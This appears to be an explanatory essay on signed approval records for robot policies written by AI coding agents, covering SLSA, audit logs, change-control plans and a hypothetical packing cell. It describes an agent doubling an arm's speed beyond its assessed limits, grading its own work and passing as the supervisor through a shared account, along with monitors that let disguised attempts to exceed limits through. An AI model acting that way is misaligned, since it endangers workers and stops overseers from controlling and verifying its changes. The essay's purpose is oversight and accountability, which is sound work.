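A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with the signer's login vouched for it. SLSA compares this to a tamper-proof seal on a food container. SLSA's guidelines do not cover the quality of the code, so the packing policy with a speed of 1.0 could have a flawless level 3 record and still stop the arm too late.

Signatures are particularly useful for neural networks because a reviewer can't detect tampering by reading the weights. Google (2025) calls a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" and treats checking its integrity and origin as a first step towards trusting it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format in which one signature covers the weights, configuration files and datasets. A robot needs this because an agent could otherwise double the speed in a separate settings file without invalidating a signature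 that covered only the weights.

Engineers often compress a network to run on a robot's own computer, which changes the network's hash, so the record has to cover the file the robot loads. A draft by Sharif, one person's proposal and not a standard, would have companies sign both the full and the compressed weights. It cites research in which attackers altered compressed models with an 88.7% success rate, and the models still passed standard security checks.

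The signature identifies a login but can't show what the login's owner understood. If the packing agent works under the supervisor's account, the agent's signature may look the same as the supervisor's.

### Approvals that don't show whether anyone checked

In *Where Accountability Lives*, first posted in August, Farrag and Saber (2026) looked for records that a person had checked an agent's code. They read the documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and followed a change through nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the code. They also read 18 policy documents from seven providers. The terms generally make the user responsible for checking what the agent produces, but the documentation describes no record that the user has done so.

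GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but it has no field for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or for what the reviewer examined. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. An injured worker can bring a claim under the EU's product liability rules years after a robot's sale, so a plant should store its own copy of the entries.

Cursor offers a product that can approve low-risk changes without a person looking at them, once someone has set the highest risk it may accept. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions.

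The study covers what companies publish, not what their customers do. It originally made eight claims that something was undocumented, and later readings refuted five of them, so Farrag and Saber may have missed a record of checking. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that an ordinary approval shows more than that someone clicked a button.

At the highest level of SLSA's *Source* requirements, two trusted people, defined as humans, must review the final version of each change and agree to it. An approval applies only in its original context, so reviewed code needs another review if someone moves it elsewhere. By the same logic, approving a policy for one packing cell should not approve it for the cell next door, where the scanner may have different settings.

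The requirements let an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", meaning trusted automation such as a program that updates software libraries. Exempting a plant's coding agent would stretch the definition, which covers automation that acts only in explicitly defined contexts and whose code no one can influence alone.

### Two proposals for robots that keep changing

If the policy is a neural network, an investigator may also need to know which data it learned from. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents a system that tracks this. AI agents review recordings of a robot's attempts at a task and decide which are suitable for training. The system freezes the chosen set and links it to the resulting policy, the policy's test results and the decision to release the policy. If the robot later starts dropping boxes, the team can look for the recordings responsible and for other policies trained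 on them.

On 500 recordings, the agents made the same decision as the experts in 482 cases. They accepted about 2% of the recordings that the experts had rejected. Policies trained on the agents' selections succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 93.1% for the experts' selections. For each batch of 30 recordings, people spent 14 minutes on work other than collecting the data, down from 90. The records themselves added less than a thousandth to the stored data, so storage space is a poor reason not to keep them. But the team did not measure the effect of record-keeping separately, and its results don't show that the records made any robot safer.

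*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that keep learning after deployment. A hash of such a robot's policy soon goes out of date, so the paper proposes instead hashing a contract that sets out what the robot may do, which bodies it may control and who may update it. The robot can learn freely within the contract, while a monitor outside the policy checks the effect of each action. Widening the contract requires the operator's signature and changes the hash, so nobody can secretly give the robot more authority.

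The researchers tested several monitors in software, without a robot, on 32 disguised attempts to exceed the limits. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75% of them through. One that tracked what each action affected let none through. This protection depends on determining an action's effect, which remains unsolved for unrestricted actions.

In the packing cell, such a contract would have stopped the agent's change only if someone had written 0.5 metres per second into it. After an injury, an investigator would also want to know which policy was running at the time, so the plant should record hashes of both the limits and the policy.

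### A record for the packing cell

Suppose the plant holds back the agent's faster policy until an engineer has reassessed the cell. She increases the scanner's detection distance from 0.70 to 1.22 metres, sets the safety controller to enforce a speed limit of 1.0 metres per second, and measures the arm's stopping distance. The plant can then approve the policy with a record like the one below. In the table, existing rules include voluntary standards, and "inference" marks anything that goes beyond them.

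| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's hash | A hash of every file the arm loads, including settings | EU law requires evidence that software changed; the hash is an inference |
| Robot, firmware and tool | Arm's serial number, firmware version, gripper model | ISO 10218 covers the equipment in the risk assessment; linking it to each policy version is an inference |
| Agent and model version | Both versions, the agent's instructions, location of its log | IEC 61508 requires the tool's version for safety software; the rest is an inference |
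| Success check and its author | Hash of the check; the agent wrote it and the engineer reviewed it | Inference |
| Operating limits | 1.0 m/s, one box, assessed space only; what enforces each limit | ISO 10218 requires the settings of safety functions; the rest is an inference |
| Safety settings | Detection distance 1.22 m; checksum matches the settings validated for 1.0 m/s | ISO 10218 requires the checksum; comparing it for each policy is an inference |
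| Independent tests | Measured stopping distance; 50 trials hidden from the agent, no failures | ISO 10218 requires validation of safety functions; the policy trials are an inference |
| Not tested | Two boxes, worn brakes, a person kneeling beside the conveyor | Inference |
| Approver and authority | Name, role, what she examined, her power to refuse | IEC 61508 requires a record of who authorised a change to safety software; the rest is an inference |
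| What ends the approval | A list of changes and an expiry date | IEC 61508 and EU law require reassessment after some changes; listing them is an inference |

The hash ties the approval to a file, but the record also needs hardware details to tie it to a machine, because the same program can become dangerous if someone fits a heavier gripper or a firmware update changes how the arm brakes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes disclosure of a machine's hardware state as a requirement with no counterpart in digital AI, so a plant can't expect ordinary software formats to have a field for it.

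If one version of the agent turns out to make a particular mistake, the plant can use the version number to find every policy that version wrote. The plant has to rely on the supplier for that number. Qin and colleagues gave the same 24 test items to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two models from different companies, and got identical answers from both. A short test may therefore not reveal that a supplier has replaced one model with another.

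The record lists who wrote the success check, what independent tests there were, and what enforces each limit. The approver can then see whether the agent judged its own work or could raise its own limits.

The entry on safety settings would be misleading if it showed only that nobody had changed them, since they were also unchanged on the night the agent made its original edit. The approver has to compare the settings with both the new policy's limits and the previous night's settings.

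The list of untested conditions stops people from reading too much into 50 clean trials. A supervisor who sees "two boxes" on it knows not to have the robot carry two. A company's lawyers might object to the list because it could be used in court to prove that the company knew about a gap in its testing. But leaving the list out wouldn't remove the gap, and an expert witness would probably find it anyway.

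No single person can vouch for the whole record. The build service can sign the hash, the tester the measurements, and the engineer her approval. The in-toto format allows this, and an example from SLSA (2023) records the test run and the human review as separate statements. But the review statement in that example contains only a result, a link and a time. A plant would have to add what the reviewer examined and what she had the authority to decide.

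The supervisor could not have filled in this record truthfully on the night of the original edit, because nobody had measured the stopping distance at 1.0 metres per second.

### Changes that end the approval

Some changes are easy for a computer to detect, while others leave every hash the same.

| Change | How the plant would notice | What needs approval again |
|---|---|---|
| Any file in the policy | The hash no longer matches | The policy, unless someone has approved such changes in advance |
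| Firmware, gripper or load | Version checks, maintenance records, scales | Stopping distance, and the tests that depend on it |
| Scanner or speed limit | The checksum no longer matches | The safety functions and every policy that relies on them |
| Success check | Its hash no longer matches | Every policy that passed only the old check |
| Worn brakes, a moved post, a new way of clearing jams | Inspection or a report from staff | The risk assessment |
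| An injury, a near miss or a fault found in the tests | A report from staff | Whatever the investigation calls into question |

An expiry date helps catch wear and gradual changes in how people work, because it forces someone to inspect the cell even if nobody has reported a problem. Each entry in the record should also state the assumption behind it. When Boeing raised the limit on MCAS, the danger depended on an assumption about pilots' reaction times, which comparing the old and new software would not have shown.

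Switching to a newer version of the coding agent ends any advance approval of the agent's future edits, because the plant based that approval on tests with the older version. The approval of a frozen policy still stands, since the policy hasn't changed.

When an approval ends because of a bad edit, the robot can go back to the last approved policy. After a hardware change, such as a heavier gripper, no earlier policy is approved for that machine either, so the arm should stay off until someone has tested a policy on it.

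### Whether approvers would read it

People may sign the record without reading it. Farrag and Saber write that one of GitHub's approval steps "compels a click, not a demonstrated judgement". They also found that customers can switch on or off, or may be able to bypass, 13 of the 15 mechanisms that hold back a change until someone or something has checked it.

Weak reviews are older than coding agents. Farrag and Saber cite a study in which only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft were about possible defects. In another study they cite, software components with little reviewer participation had more defects after release. This suggests that the quality of a review matters more than whether one took place, though it doesn't prove that careful review prevents defects.

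A ten-field form could make careless approval worse by giving approvers more boxes to tick. Software should fill in the hashes, versions and checksums so the approver can concentrate on whether the limits match the scanner and whether the tests cover the likely dangers. The plant could also test its approvers by occasionally submitting a policy with a known fault, such as a doubled speed, and counting how often they reject it.

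Careful approvers would still run out of time. An engineer who needs 90 minutes to examine a version can handle five in a 7.5-hour working day. Eight agents that each produce a version every hour would give her 192 a day. *RoboLineage*, which sent 74 of the 500 recordings to people for inspection, also warns that the review queue could become a bottleneck. Qin and colleagues expect people who must sign too often to start signing as a ritual.

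### Approving a range of changes in advance

The engineer could instead approve a range of permitted changes once and examine only the versions that fall outside it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for coding agents. A person still approves each finished result at the second-highest level, but at the highest, people approve only exceptions and the policies that govern the agent.

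The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance, under a power Congress gave it in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Changes that don't follow the plan may need a new submission.

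A plan for the packing cell could have the same parts:

- **Permitted changes:** new paths and grips for one box, at up to 1.0 metres per second and within the assessed space. Heavier loads, new tools, and edits to the tests, the safety controller or the plan itself would need separate approval.
- **Protocol:** each version must pass tests hidden from the agent and then run for an hour with nobody in the cell. If it fails, the arm returns to the last approved version.
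- **Assessment:** the engineer works out the worst that a permitted change could do, including several small changes together.

The build and test systems would still sign a separate record for each nightly version, and that record would refer to the plan the engineer had signed. Qin and colleagues similarly suggest a lighter signature for routine extensions of a robot's authority within a range someone has already approved.

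Approving a plan for changes in advance is the most practical answer to the problem of pace, but the FDA precedent only partly supports it. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas for most robot cells the plant or the integrator would approve its own. A plan can also be too broad. One that permitted "any change that improves throughput" would have permitted the doubled speed. Plans work best for a fixed arm, because the safety controller can enforce the limits of the permitted range. A humanoid's balance controller has no such outer limit, so a humanoid's plan would have to require physical stopping tests of every version.

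### Trade secrets

The maker of a policy may not want competitors to see its code, and the agent's supplier may want to keep its model private. A signed record doesn't have to reveal either. The plant can give an inspector the file's hash now and keep the file itself private. If a court later orders disclosure, the hash will show whether the plant has handed over the same file.

A hash can reveal its content when that content is easy to guess. If a settings file contains only a speed, a competitor can hash every plausible speed until one matches. Hashing the settings together with a long random number prevents this. A public log could also reveal who signs a plant's policies and how often those policies change, so a plant may prefer a private log that an outside party holds.

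SLSA lets an organisation mark some properties in a record as internal. That would be reasonable for the agent's instructions, but not for the operating limits or the list of untested conditions. The people who work in the cell need both, and neither reveals much about how the policy works.

### A signature without control

The most serious objection is that a named approver may take the blame for something they could not control. Farrag and Saber cite Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the responsibility for a system's failure. The packing cell's supervisor is in this position, because they didn't choose the agent's instructions, design the scanner's settings or know that those settings depended on the old speed. With a signed record, the plant could name the supervisor within minutes of an injury, but it would have more trouble finding the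 people who made the earlier decisions.

The attestation should name people, because an approval without a name gives nobody a reason to look closely, but it should name each person only for what they control. The integrator can sign for the scanner's settings, the person who instructed the agent for the instructions, and the approver for the decision to release. The entry on authority should state whether the approver had the training to judge the change, enough time to examine it, and the power to refuse it even if that stopped production.

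Article 26 of the EU AI Act already has a similar rule, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk, so a plant would usually have to adopt the rule voluntarily.

A plant can claim on paper that its approver has authority, so an investigator should look at what happened when she used it. If she has signed 300 versions and refused none, the agent may have done excellent work, or she may have had no real choice. Her response to policies made faulty on purpose would help distinguish the two, as would any case where she stopped production and managers supported her. If nobody at the plant has that authority, the loading program should reject the policy, and a manager who runs it anyway should have to sign personally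 for that decision.
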